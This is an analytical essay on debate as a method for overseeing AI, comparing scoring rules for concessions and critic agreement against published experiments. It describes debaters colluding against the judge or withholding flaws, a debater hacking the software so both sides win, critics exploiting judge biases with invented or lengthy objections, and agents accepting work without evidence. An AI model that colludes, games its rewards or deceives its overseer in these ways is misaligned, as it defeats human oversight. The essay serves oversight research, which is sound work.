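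Demski may have conceded slightly more than he needed to. If lies are harder to find, a losing debater has fewer to use, but it can still gain from each one it finds. With p = 0.1 and an 80 per cent chance of refutation, such a lie is worth 0.28 if the penalty is 1 and −0.44 if the penalty is 2. So the larger penalty could still change what a losing debater does during training. Shah objected that it could also stop a debater from raising a true objection, and Demski could not show which effect would be larger.

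Shah gave up a different claim, that Demski's assumption about defeaters implied that any correct answer could be broken down into smaller questions, each simple enough for a person to check. Demski's counterexample was the question of what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. The answer might be fish, but no argument available today could establish it. Shah agreed that he had been talking only about answers that someone can defend until the objections run out. He also accepted that if false defeaters are harder to find than true ones, one could argue that debate will lead to honest behaviour in practice.

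The exchange produced another way to stop a losing debater from arguing forever. In Shah's version of debate, the first debater supports its answer with several smaller claims, and its opponent must dispute one of them or concede. Each dispute brings the debate closer to something the judge can check directly, so an opponent that is wrong eventually runs out of claims to dispute. Demski pointed out that this works only if the rules force the opponent to attack a specific claim. Otherwise, someone arguing that 2 + 2 = 5 could ignore the proof that it equals 4 and say that 2 + 3 = 6, so 2 + 2 must be one less. If challenged on 2 + 3, they could say that 2 + 4 = 7, and so on, without ever reaching a contradiction. Shah preferred rules that make each side examine the other's argument. Such rules would help the honest side win, but they wouldn't by themselves give the losing side a reason to concede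 early.

### Early concessions and training

Honest debaters concede so early that their debates provide little training data on refuting lies, which Demski wants the models to do well. Suppose the second debater objects in 5 per cent of debates, and the first answers 5 per cent of those objections. Ten thousand debates would then contain 500 objections and only 25 replies.

Demski doesn't expect this to slow training much, because if the first debater starts giving worse answers, the second can earn points by speaking up. But this works only if the second debater can still find the flaw and explain it to the judge. With p = 0.1 and a penalty of 2, lying becomes worthwhile once the chance of refutation falls below 56 per cent, and a debater that has rarely had to refute anything may well succeed less often than that. Developers might not notice, because debates would be short whether the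 second debater was conceding to good answers or to bad ones it couldn't refute.

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski thinks it best to let the second debater concede immediately, because if the first answer is very good, the second debater may have to lie to offer a different one. Requiring both debaters to answer before either may concede would produce more arguments to learn from and always give the judge two answers to compare.

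One commenter discussed whether a judge can trust an answer that nobody contests. A judge who assumes that at least one debater is honest can trust the answer, since an honest opponent would have objected to a false one. Demski didn't want judges to rely on this assumption during training, when it might often be untrue. He preferred that they judge each statement on its merits.

Demski also suggested aiming first for a limited kind of honesty, in which no statement has an immediate honest rebuttal. He thinks this is easier to train than honesty that holds up over a whole debate, because a single reply can expose a violation. A judge could then trust an argument that a debater could refute by pointing out one error, such as a proposed delivery route with its distances listed, but not the claimed result of an enormous calculation. Once the debaters reached this standard, developers could freeze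 a copy and let the judge consult it during the next version's training.

With this help, the judge should recognise more complicated defeaters. That would raise the chance that a true rebuttal succeeds and lower the chance that a false one does, which changing the penalty can't do directly. Demski warned that each time the judge improved, the debaters might stop meeting even the limited standard until they adapted.

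## How a reward for agreement can stop debaters from pointing out flaws

Demski gave up zero-sum scoring in order to penalize lying, and he doubted that this would lead to collusion. Vojtěch Kovařík, by contrast, argues that if developers use debate to find flaws in an AI system's answers, the scoring must be zero-sum, meaning that one debater loses whatever the other gains.

Under win-or-lose scoring, a debater has no reason to keep quiet about a flaw it can explain, but some well-meant rule changes would give it a reason. For example, developers might penalise both debaters when a debate is inconclusive, or reward both when both propose good solutions. Kovařík thinks such rules would probably make discussions between people more productive but would very likely break debate as a safety method.

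### A fatal flaw that is hard to explain

In Kovařík's example, a debater notices a fatal flaw in its opponent's proposal. Pointing out the flaw would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 per cent but also create a 10 per cent chance of confusing the judge. He concludes that the debater should speak up if confusion means a draw, and stay silent if it means both debaters lose.

Kovařík doesn't give the debater's initial chance of winning, or say whether the 5 per cent already accounts for the confusion. His conclusion follows on one reading, where the debater starts with an even chance, and raising the flaw confuses the judge 10 per cent of the time and otherwise lifts the chance of winning to 55 per cent. With a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, the expected reward for staying silent is 0. If both debaters get 0 when the judge is confused, the expected reward for raising the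 flaw is 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.09. If they both get −1 instead, it is 0.09 − 0.1 = −0.01, so the debater does slightly better by saying nothing.

On another reading, the debater wins 55 per cent of all debates, including those in which the judge gets confused. Raising the flaw is then worth 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 even if confusion counts as a double loss, so the debater should speak up under both rules. Kovařík calls speaking up "counterproductive" under the modified rule, so the first reading is probably closer to what he meant.

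The debater's choice makes a difference of only 0.01 to the debater, but it affects the judge more. If the debater stays silent, the judge accepts the flawed proposal half the time. If the debater points out the flaw, this falls to 40.5 per cent, assuming that a confused judge accepts neither proposal.

The result also depends on the debater's chance of winning. With the same 5-point gain and 10 per cent risk, and with confusion leading to a double loss, raising the flaw increases a debater's expected reward by 0.03 if its chance of winning is 30 per cent, but reduces it by 0.07 if that chance is 80 per cent. Raising the flaw stops being worthwhile at 45 per cent, because a debater that already expects to lose has little to lose from a double loss. The penalty therefore discourages debaters that are level or ahead from raising the flaw, including honest debaters that could have strengthened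 their case by doing so.

A milder penalty does less harm. If each debater lost 0.5 whenever the judge was confused, the debater with an even chance would gain 0.04 by pointing out the flaw. But if the flaw were harder to explain and confused the judge 20 per cent of the time, staying silent would be better by 0.02 under the same penalty. Kovařík claims more generally that any departure from fully opposed rewards will probably create a trade-off between exposing flaws and keeping the debaters' total reward high. How many flaws go unmentioned depends on the size of the departure.

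### Who pays for a concession

Suppose developers score a concession 0 instead of −1. They can keep the game zero-sum by giving the opponent 0 as well or, more generally, by giving the opponent −c when the conceding debater gets c. Or they can still give the opponent the full 1 for winning, but then the game is no longer zero-sum.

In a single debate, a debater should concede under either rule whenever its chance of winning is below 50 per cent, but the rules affect its opponent differently. If a debater has a 10 per cent chance of winning, its expected reward from arguing on is −0.8 and its opponent's is 0.8. Conceding raises the debater's reward by 0.8 under both rules. Under the zero-sum rule, it also lowers the opponent's reward by 0.8, so the opponent does better if the debater keeps arguing. Under the other rule, it raises the opponent's reward by 0.2, so both do better if the debater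 concedes.

The zero-sum rule can fail to reward good answers over bad ones when c is 0. If debaters can judge their chances accurately, whoever is behind always concedes, and both get 0. Setting c at −0.5 avoids this, because the debater with the better case still gets 0.5 when the other concedes. But debaters then concede only when their chance of winning is below 25 per cent, rather than below 50.

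If the winner still gets 1 when its opponent concedes, good answers keep their full reward and the debater who concedes loses nothing. But the pair then gets a total of 1 if one of them concedes at once and 0 if they argue to a verdict. A debater with a 60 per cent chance of exposing a false answer would expect 0.2 from arguing and 0 from conceding, so it should still argue in a single game against a separate opponent. The larger total matters to it only if it can get a share.

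### How debaters could share the surplus

A reward for agreement can have this effect when the same two debaters meet repeatedly. Suppose they take turns conceding, and the one who concedes gets 0 while the other gets 1. Each averages 0.5 per debate, whereas two evenly matched debaters that always argue average 0. Now suppose the debater whose turn it is to concede notices a flaw that gives it an 80 per cent chance of winning. Exposing the flaw has an expected reward of 0.6, compared with 0 for conceding. But if the opponent responds by arguing in the next debate, the debater can expect 0 from that debate instead of 1. Its expected total over the two debates is then 0.6 if it exposes the flaw and 1 if it lets the flaw pass.

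This can't happen in a zero-sum game. Irving and colleagues point out that even if debaters remember earlier debates, optimal play doesn't change, because a debater can do at least as well by treating each debate separately. It also can't happen if the debaters have no memory and training rewards each debate on its own. Demski relied on a similar condition.

Some recent evidence suggests that language models can learn lax checking from repeated play. *PROVE* (2026) studies a game in which agents accept or reject work, sometimes without evidence. If p is the chance that accepting is the right verdict, accepting earns 10p on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting without evidence earns more on average whenever p is above one half. The agents increasingly did this as they learned from feedback within the game. In one set of runs, 98 of 100 agents wrote a private reflection that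 relaxed the rule on evidence before they first accepted work without it. A further penalty of 10 for each accepted error would raise the threshold to two thirds, but agents checking mostly good work would still favour accepting it without evidence. *PROVE* calls this collusion, although an agent can gain from it without any favour in return. The study is better evidence that models pick up habits from rewards over many rounds than that two debaters would make a deal.

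Sharing weights might also stop debaters from pointing out flaws. Irving and colleagues recommend that both debaters use the same weights, so that neither is much stronger than the other. Kenton and colleagues did this by training one model as both solver and critic, with about half of each batch for each role. The judge's votes gave the two roles rewards that added up to 1, so the model couldn't raise its average reward across the roles by arguing less forcefully against itself. It could if a win scored 1, a loss scored −1, and a concession scored 0 and gave the opponent 1. A model that always conceded when it spoke second would then average 0.5 across the two roles, compared with 0 for arguing, and the judge would receive the first answer unchallenged whether or not it was true.

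Shared weights alone aren't enough to produce this. If training credits each statement only with the reward of the role that made it, a debater that concedes with a 60 per cent chance of winning still earns 0 instead of 0.2, so training should discourage that concession. The total reward affects training directly if developers train both roles on their combined reward, or keep whichever version of the model has the highest average reward. Even if developers do neither, copies of a model learn the same habits, which could make it easier for them to settle into a pattern without agreeing on one. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations, because this would make intentional lies trivial to discover. In a game where the debaters can raise their total reward, the same access might help them coordinate.

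### Working together against the judge

A bonus for apparent honesty has the same effect as too large a reward for conceding. Irving and colleagues rejected this bonus because it invites collusion. Suppose each debater gets 0.5 whenever both seem honest. A debater that catches its opponent lying can stay silent and take the certain 0.5, or it can expose the lie for an expected reward of 2p − 1, where p is its chance of persuading the judge. Exposing the lie is the better choice only if p is above 75 per cent, so lies that are hard to expose would go unchallenged.

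Debaters might also bypass the scoring rule. Irving and colleagues describe a debater that hacks the debate software so that both sides "win forever". Its opponent could win by reporting the attempt, but Irving and colleagues are uneasy about relying on this.

A commenter on Kovařík's argument gives a physical version of it. Each system's goal is a high voltage in its own wire, and the judge has a switch that sends a one-volt pulse to one wire or the other. Both systems could gain by persuading the judge to open their cases and connect both wires to a much stronger power source, even though they seem to be opponents. The commenter adds that two systems can learn different goals from the same training. One system's goal might be for a finger to press the reward button, while the other's might be for current to flow under the button. These events always happened together in training, but outside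 training the systems may find a plan that achieves both goals.

Different beliefs can have the same effect. Kovařík accepts this and gives his own example, in which one person believes something is chocolate and an enemy believes it is poison, so both are happy for the first person to eat it. Kovařík had assumed that the debaters were copies of each other, which would remove most such disagreements. Sharing weights therefore helps here, even though it may also help debaters coordinate when there is a surplus.

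Kovařík treats hacking and tampering as problems that developers must solve for any advanced AI system, whether or not it debates. Even after they solve these, debate must still prevent the two systems from persuading the judge to reward both, and he thinks non-zero-sum rewards undermine that safeguard.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) argues instead for a deliberately non-zero-sum debate, in which agents supply missing evidence and look for weaknesses on both sides. In its mathematical model, competing debaters send uninformative messages, so the judge does no better than with no debate. Collaborating debaters can reduce the judge's error, but only if their messages contain new information about the answer. Colluding debaters would not need to provide any, so the result doesn't answer Kovařík's question about what debaters will say once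 training has made them good at collecting rewards. He does accept that penalising both sides for confusion may be useful when the purpose is to improve the judge's reasoning.

Competitive debate between people can also be informative. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about short stories that the judge hadn't read. Judges began close to 50–50 and reached the right answer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they questioned a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

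### Debates that end undecided

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a design, developed with New York University, in which the judge can leave a debate undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case. This is meant to stop a debater from winning with an argument too tangled for anyone to refute. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman says that if a debater hasn't fully proved its answer, the judge should stay at 50–50 even when that debater has clearly argued better.

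Neither source lists a separate score for an undecided debate, but scoring debaters by the judge's confidence implies one. In Anthropic's training runs, each debater's reward was the difference between the judge model's raw scores for the two answers, positive for one debater and negative for the other. This difference is the logarithm of the odds, so if the judge is 75 per cent sure of A, A gets about 1.1 and B gets about −1.1. If the judge is at 50–50, both get 0. An undecided debate is therefore a draw, and under that rule Kovařík's debater should point out the flaw.

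The runs didn't fully test this because the judge had to choose an answer each time. The update's author says in a comment that the team left out abstention mainly for simplicity. The team also added a bonus from a separate model that rated each argument, so the rewards didn't exactly cancel. But a debater couldn't change its opponent's bonus by not pointing out the opponent's errors, and later experiments showed that the bonus was unnecessary.

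Michael and colleagues also let judges finish undecided, but they rewarded each debater with the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave that debater's answer. The debaters' combined reward is highest when the judge learns nothing and stays at 50–50, where each gets −1, for a total of −2. At 75–25 they get about −0.42 and −2, for a total of about −2.42, and at 90–10 the total falls to about −3.47.

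The logarithmic score still gives each debater a reason to persuade the judge in a single debate, but it discourages risky objections. Suppose the judge is at 50–50, and an objection will move the judge to 75 per cent in the debater's favour if it succeeds and to 25 per cent if it fails. The objection is worth making under Anthropic's score if it is more likely to succeed than not, but under the logarithmic score it needs a 63 per cent chance of success. The human debaters competed for places on leaderboards and couldn't see who their opponents were until afterwards, which would have made it hard to trade favours. A model trained on the same score over many debates might learn to withhold risky objections.

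Scoring an undecided debate as a draw also gives a losing debater a reason to confuse the judge. If an obscure argument produces a draw 40 per cent of the time and otherwise loses, its expected reward is −0.6, which is better than the −1 for conceding. A penalty for confusion would discourage this, but the same penalty stopped Kovařík's debater from pointing out flaws. Developers could instead give a debater −0.5 for conceding and its opponent 0.5. The losing debater would then do better to concede than to confuse the judge, and because the two rewards sum to zero, the debaters would have no surplus to share.

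## Prover and critic formats in which the critic may agree

Many recent experiments give the two debaters unequal roles. A prover (called a "proposer" in several papers) puts forward an answer, and a critic, which has no answer of its own, examines it. If the prover tells the town clerk that clause 31 blocks an early exit, and the critic reads all ninety pages and finds this is correct, the critic has no true objection to make. It also can't open with a different answer, as Bob could have done instead of arguing for Bali.

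The problem gets worse as the prover improves. If the prover is right 90% of the time, a critic rewarded only for objecting will be attacking correct answers in 90% of its training.

Usually the critic comments once before the verdict, though a longer version also lets the prover reply. The critic normally wins when the prover loses, so a critic that agrees with a right answer, and is believed, gets the lowest possible score. (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has the second player assign probabilities instead of agreeing or objecting.)

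### What agreeing should pay

The threshold for conceding works the same way for a critic. If it gets 1 when the judge rejects the answer and −1 otherwise, an objection that succeeds with probability w is worth 2w − 1 on average. With c as the reward for agreeing, the critic should object when

w > (1 + c) / 2.

Suppose an objection to a clear flaw succeeds 80 per cent of the time, an objection to a subtle flaw succeeds 45 per cent of the time because the judge often can't follow it, and an invented objection to a correct answer succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Objecting is then worth 0.6, −0.1 and −0.6 respectively, and the critic's best move depends on c as follows.

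| Reward for agreeing (c) | Objects if w is above | Clear flaw (w = 0.8) | Subtle flaw (w = 0.45) | No flaw (w = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | objects | objects | objects |
| −0.3 | 0.35 | objects | objects | agrees |
| 0 | 0.5 | objects | agrees | agrees |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | agrees | agrees | agrees |

If agreement counts as a draw (c = 0), the critic lets the subtle flaw pass, because it would lose that argument slightly more often than it would win it. Any c between −0.6 and −0.1 gives the right result in all three cases. In general, c must be higher than 2w − 1 for the most persuasive invented objection and lower than 2w − 1 for the real flaw that is hardest to explain. The critic loses a little whenever it honestly agrees, which is acceptable because it would lose more by inventing a flaw.

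If the game stays zero-sum, c also affects the prover, which gets −c when the critic agrees. At c = −0.3, a right answer earns the prover 0.3, a subtly flawed one 0.1 and a clearly flawed one −0.6. At c = −0.5, a right answer earns 0.5 and the other two rewards don't change, so the prover has more reason to be right. The best value is therefore near the bottom of the range, although a small mistake in estimating how well invented objections work could then lead the critic to invent them again.

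At c = −1, where the critic attacks everything, the prover still gets 0.6 for a right answer, 0.1 for an answer with a subtle flaw and −0.6 for an answer with a clear one. So a critic that never agrees can train an accurate prover, as long as real flaws persuade the judge more often than invented ones. This may be why accuracy held up in the Google DeepMind experiment while the critic was nitpicking. Kenton and colleagues also discuss concurrent training runs, again on mathematics, in which the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques and the prover's accuracy rose anyway. But at c = −1 the judge learns nothing from the fact that the critic objected, because the critic always objects.

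### When invented flaws work as well as real ones

The workable range for c can disappear. If invented objections succeed half the time and objections to subtle flaws succeed 45 per cent of the time, c must be above 0 to stop the inventions but below −0.1 to get the subtle flaws reported. Developers could settle for a c between 0 and 0.6, which would still expose clear flaws. But if the judge has a 60 per cent chance of accepting any objection, whatever its merits, the critic's chance of winning is the same for every answer, so no value of c can make its choice depend on the answer. The critic always objects when c is below 0.2 and never objects when c is above 0.2.

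In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, before the team limited the length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost all problems, because the judge was biased towards length. Objecting to a right answer then had an expected reward of nearly 1, so hardly any reward for agreeing could have competed. The word limit restored the balance by making invented objections less persuasive. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it also keeps the critic from explaining subtle errors fully, so it can lower both ends of the range of workable rewards for agreeing.

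Even with the limit, the reward for agreeing was too low. The critic's complaints about ambiguous wording rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes but occasionally won some. A complaint that wins one vote in eight earns 0.125 on their scale, while agreeing with an answer the judge unanimously accepts earns 0. A reward of 0.2 for agreeing, equivalent to c = −0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, would have made agreeing the better choice.

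An agreement must also be binding. In a four-turn version of the concurrent runs, the critic learned to say in its first turn that the solution appeared correct and then to call it wrong in its last, when the prover could no longer answer. If the rules had given a reward of c for the first statement, the critic could have collected it and attacked anyway.

### A critic that chooses its side

In the format that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic reads the prover's answer, reasons about it, and must commit to agreeing or disagreeing. The two models then give two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. For comparison, the same judge assessed answers after "consultancy", in which the prover defends its answer without a critic.

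The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. Elasky and colleagues measured the judge by macro-F1, which is the average of its F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it applies the label with the share of answers deserving that label that it finds. If 60 per cent of answers were right, a judge that approved everything would be 60 per cent accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.375.

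| Prover and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt. In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. When the critics erred, they mostly agreed with wrong answers, particularly on the puzzles. This is the opposite of what Kenton and colleagues' trained critic did, as one would expect from critics with no reward at stake, since they had no reason to invent flaws.

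Elasky and colleagues think debate helps under two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says instead of summarising it. Neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairings. The team reviewed the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts and found that the judge had verified the answer for itself in 67 to 82 per cent of them when there was no critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent when there was one. The team treats this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

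There is some reason to doubt the second condition. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, which would also happen if the judge copied the critic. The team later published the judge's recall (roughly, the share of answers it labelled correctly) for three pairings, split by whether the critic was right. For the larger Qwen pairing, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The corresponding figures were 0.903 and 0.564 for gpt-oss, and 0.775 and 0.522 for the smaller Qwen pairing. The critic probably goes wrong on harder questions, where the judge would do worse anyway, but the team concluded that the judges were probably rubber-stamping the critic.

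A judge that defers to the critic changes how large the reward for agreeing, c, must be. A rough guess from the larger Qwen pairing is that real objections succeed 87.5 per cent of the time and mistaken ones 53 per cent. At those rates, c would have to be between about 0.07 and 0.75, so the critic would need a positive reward for agreeing. The guess is rough because the recall figures behind it mix objections with agreements and come from untrained critics. A critic trained to win would learn which made-up objections the judge believes, which would raise the lower limit.

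Rebuttals made almost no difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the prover's answer and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time. The Gemini judge had a macro-F1 of 0.896 with openings only and 0.906 with the full debate. If this holds more widely, developers could end a debate once the critic has given its stance and reason. But the experiment involved no training, and rebuttals may matter more during training. Kenton and colleagues found that letting the prover reply gave no advantage with their normal judge. When they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, the reply raised accuracy nearly to the level the normal judge reached without one.

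Comparing debate only with consultancy can also overstate its benefit. On a set of mathematics problems that Elasky's team added later, the gpt-oss judge's macro-F1 was 0.746 with debate, 0.682 with consultancy, and 0.750 when it saw only the prover's answer. The critic therefore only restored what the judge had lost to one-sided advocacy. For the three successful pairings on code and puzzles, debate also beat the answer-only baseline, by 15 to 19 points.

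### A reward that uses known answers

The critics in these experiments received no reward for their choices, but the team has proposed one for training them. If the critic disagrees with the prover, one side gains and the other loses, as usual. If it agrees, both get a penalty if they are wrong and nothing otherwise.

This makes c depend on the truth. With a penalty of 1, agreeing is worth 0 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. A critic that has seen the subtle flaw should now report it, because objecting is worth −0.1. If the answer is right, the critic should agree, because inventing a flaw is worth −0.6. A critic that thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of an error it can't yet locate expects −0.3 from agreeing. It should object only if its best objection would succeed more than 35 per cent of the time. Nobody has to find the right value of c in advance, and the scheme works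 until invented flaws succeed more than half the time. Agreement also never gives the pair more in total than arguing would, so colluding debaters have no surplus to share.

The reward works less well for the prover. A right answer that the critic accepts earns the prover 0. A subtly flawed answer, which the critic attacks and the judge accepts 55 per cent of the time, earns it 0.1 on average. The prover would therefore do slightly better by giving answers with flaws that are hard to explain. Developers could fix this by rewarding the prover for right answers that the critic accepts.

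The bigger limitation is that someone has to know whether the answer is right. Test cases can establish this for programming problems, but Kenton and colleagues point out that developers who had such labels would train on them directly. Debate is meant for questions without them. Spot checks might be a compromise. If experts checked one agreement in five, the average penalty for agreeing with a wrong answer would be 0.2, still enough to make the critic report the subtle flaw. But if a flaw were so obscure that the judge accepted the objection only 35 per cent of the time, objecting would be worth −0.3, and the critic would do better to agree.

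Known answers may not be enough to train a good critic either. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the prover and rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether by supporting a right answer or refuting a wrong one. The critic's reward rose only slowly, even though the model could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. This reward removes the incentive to invent flaws, but a critic that can identify the right answer can still fail to convince the judge.

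### Does the critic have to be an opponent?

Julian Michael, the first author of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, raised two objections in an online discussion of Elasky's results. One was that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are evenly split, and consultancy makes judges approve too much, so debate might score better without being more informative. The team replied that plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 percentage points for the larger Qwen pairing on code and by about 11 points for both pairings on the puzzles.

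Michael's other objection was that the format isn't adversarial debate. The critic reasons about which side to take, both models can see that reasoning, and the critic then says what it thinks. This sounded to him like a "scaffolded grader", a more elaborate way of having a model mark answers. He thinks research on overseeing stronger systems has to test the adversarial case, where a debater may be trying to mislead.

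The team agreed that its format is not adversarial. They chose it partly to make the comparison with consultancy fair, since neither format forces a model to defend something it believes is false, and they don't assume that half of all answers are wrong. They plan to train models both with the reward described above and with a zero-sum reward.

Michael seems right about what the existing results can support. A critic with no reward at stake will usually say what it thinks, so its honesty is weak evidence about a critic trained for thousands of rounds to maximize a reward. The Honest Broker critic is a discouraging precedent, but its reward made agreement the worst possible outcome. Nobody has yet reported results for a critic trained with a better-chosen reward for agreeing, and that experiment would do more to settle the disagreement than further tests of untrained models.

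*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for cooperation. It models training as a long series of yes-or-no questions. The prover proposes an answer to each, the two debaters exchange arguments, and the judge announces which answer the exchange supports. The debaters don't know at the start how the judge decides, and they never see the true answers. Earlier theory mostly assumed that the debaters already knew the judge's rule, in which case competing to win leads the prover to the truth. Lechner and colleagues show that when debaters have to learn the rule, there are cases where opposing debaters never learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters do so after a fixed number of mistakes. A cooperating critic can choose the arguments whose verdicts reveal the most about how the judge decides, which an opponent has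 no reason to do.

This doesn't give developers a reward to use, because the cooperating debaters try to make as few mistakes as possible, and only someone who knew the true answers could reward them for that. The same paper shows that learning from a judge can be very sensitive to the judge's errors. For some problems that debaters could learn from a perfect judge while making d mistakes, a judge who gives k wrong verdicts leads them to make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k, however they learn. With d = 5 and k = 20, that would be on the order of 100 mistakes.

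### Forbidding the critic to agree

In other experiments, the critic may not agree. In 2024, an earlier Google DeepMind team, also led by Zachary Kenton, tested an "open debate" in which one debater chose its answer and the other had to argue against it. If the first debater chose correctly, the second had to argue for something false, so the judge was bound to see some misleading arguments. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images improved on consultancy by less than it had in earlier studies where the judge couldn't see the text under discussion.

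The research group Arcadia Alignment did the same in 2026, in a study that imitates training without changing any model's weights. For each question, the team generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest format, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored every combination. Choosing the best-scoring of, say, ten solutions stands in for training the prover, and choosing the most damaging critique stands in for training the critic. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 28 questions in programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs. In the prompts, the team told the critic that it was "forbidden from conceding", and told the prover the same about its rebuttal.

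The critics had to attack at once, without reasoning privately first. They often listed several supposed flaws, realised that these were not flaws, and only then found a real one. By then the judge had good reason to distrust them. In the formula, the false charges lowered w for the true one. Private reasoning might have fixed most of this, but a rule that let the critic withdraw a charge or decline to make one would also have helped.

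One transcript shows how this affects the judge. The prover had guessed an incorrect formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases, found that the formula seemed to match each one, called the matches accidental, and insisted that the formula must fail somewhere. The judge still gave the prover a 59 per cent chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic claimed that for a tree with a centre and two branches of one step each, the true average was 4, while the formula gives 6. The judge then put the prover's chance at zero.

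Arcadia presents this as a successful counterexample, and the formula does fail there, but the true average is 5. The walk takes one step to the first branch, one back, and then three more on average to reach the other. So the judge reached the right verdict by accepting a confident miscalculation. A judge that accepts a wrong number against a wrong answer might well accept one against a right answer, which is how invented objections succeed as often as real ones.

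In another transcript, the solution was again wrong, but even the strongest critique didn't include an input on which it failed. The critic worked through an example, found that the program gave the right result, and said that it might fail on a longer one. If the rules had rewarded this critic for agreeing whenever its objection was unlikely to succeed, it would have endorsed a wrong solution. The right value of c therefore depends on the critic's skill as well as on the judge, and it will change as the critic improves.

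Arcadia Alignment also found that adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate than selecting on the judge's opinion alone, but that selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference. A follow-up analysis suggests that most of the benefit came from averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques. If that holds in real training, developers could leave the critic untrained and let it agree whenever it found nothing wrong, so they would not need to set a reward for agreeing.

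Kenton and colleagues found evidence against this. In their preliminary runs, training the prover against a frozen critic worked no better than training it with no critic, and a version that permitted draws did no better either. They concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the prover. The two findings may be compatible, because selecting the best of ten or twenty solutions puts far less pressure on a critic than a full training run, which gives the prover time to find whatever the critic overlooks. Arcadia acknowledges that a trained critic might matter only once the prover has learned to exploit an untrained one.

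## Prover-estimator debate, where leaving an estimate undisputed scores zero

A critic can be certain that an answer is wrong and still have no objection to make. Barnes and Christiano found this in their trials with people, and their RSA-2048 debate is an example. They call an argument obfuscated when it contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

Suppose a prover claims that a number is prime. It divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which. If the critic picks a range at random each round and the prover divides that range into ten again, the critic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the false claim after three rounds.

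With that chance of winning, the critic should concede if c is above −0.998. But the judge would take the concession as agreement that the number is prime. Changing c doesn't solve this, because the critic has no move that means "this is wrong, but I can't show you where".

The prover may not be able to write out every step for the judge. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the version of a computation that a person can follow may be far too long to write out, even when the AI system's own version is short. Debates therefore follow a single path through the argument, which someone has to choose.

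In the original recursive format, the opponent chooses which part of the argument to debate next. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives that choice to the prover. The opponent becomes an "estimator", which only assigns each part a probability of being true.

### How a round works

1. The prover splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim.
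3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high, too low or correct.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim, and the prover splits it in turn.

The judge scores a round by comparing the estimator's probabilities for the new claims with its earlier estimate for the claim they support. Suppose the estimator gave 90 per cent to "most studies find that this drug works", and then gave nearly every study a low probability of finding that. By its own later estimates, 90 per cent was too high. The judge decides only in the last round whether a claim is true.

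In round k, the prover gets r^k if it disputed the estimate in the right direction and −r^k if it disputed it wrongly, where r is a constant greater than 2. If it called the estimate correct, it gets 0. The estimator gets the negative of the prover's total, so the game is zero-sum and the two can't both gain by leaving estimates undisputed.

With r = 3, a dispute in round 2 wins or loses 9 points. If the prover is 60 per cent confident that an estimate is too high, its expected score from disputing it is 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 9 = 1.8. Suppose instead that it sees a 45 per cent chance that the estimate is too high, a 25 per cent chance that it is too low and a 30 per cent chance that it is about right. Its best dispute then has an expected score of 0.45 × 9 − 0.55 × 9 = −0.9, so it should call the estimate correct. In every round, the threshold for disputing is a 50 per cent chance of being right,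 because the possible gain and loss stay equal as they grow.

When the prover declines to dispute an estimate, it concedes only that estimate. It still defends its answer and can dispute another estimate in the next round for higher stakes. The estimator doesn't need a way to concede, because it can express degrees of agreement or doubt. In the prime-number debate, the critic had no way to indicate that one of the ten claims was probably false without saying which. The estimator can do this by giving each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true.

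### Scoring by the size of the error

These simplified scores don't quite work when the estimator is honestly unsure. If exactly one of the ten claims is false, the prover can pick a claim at random and call the 90 per cent estimate too low. If the judge then checks the claim, the prover will be right nine times out of ten and gain 0.8 of the stake on average, even though no one could have made a better estimate.

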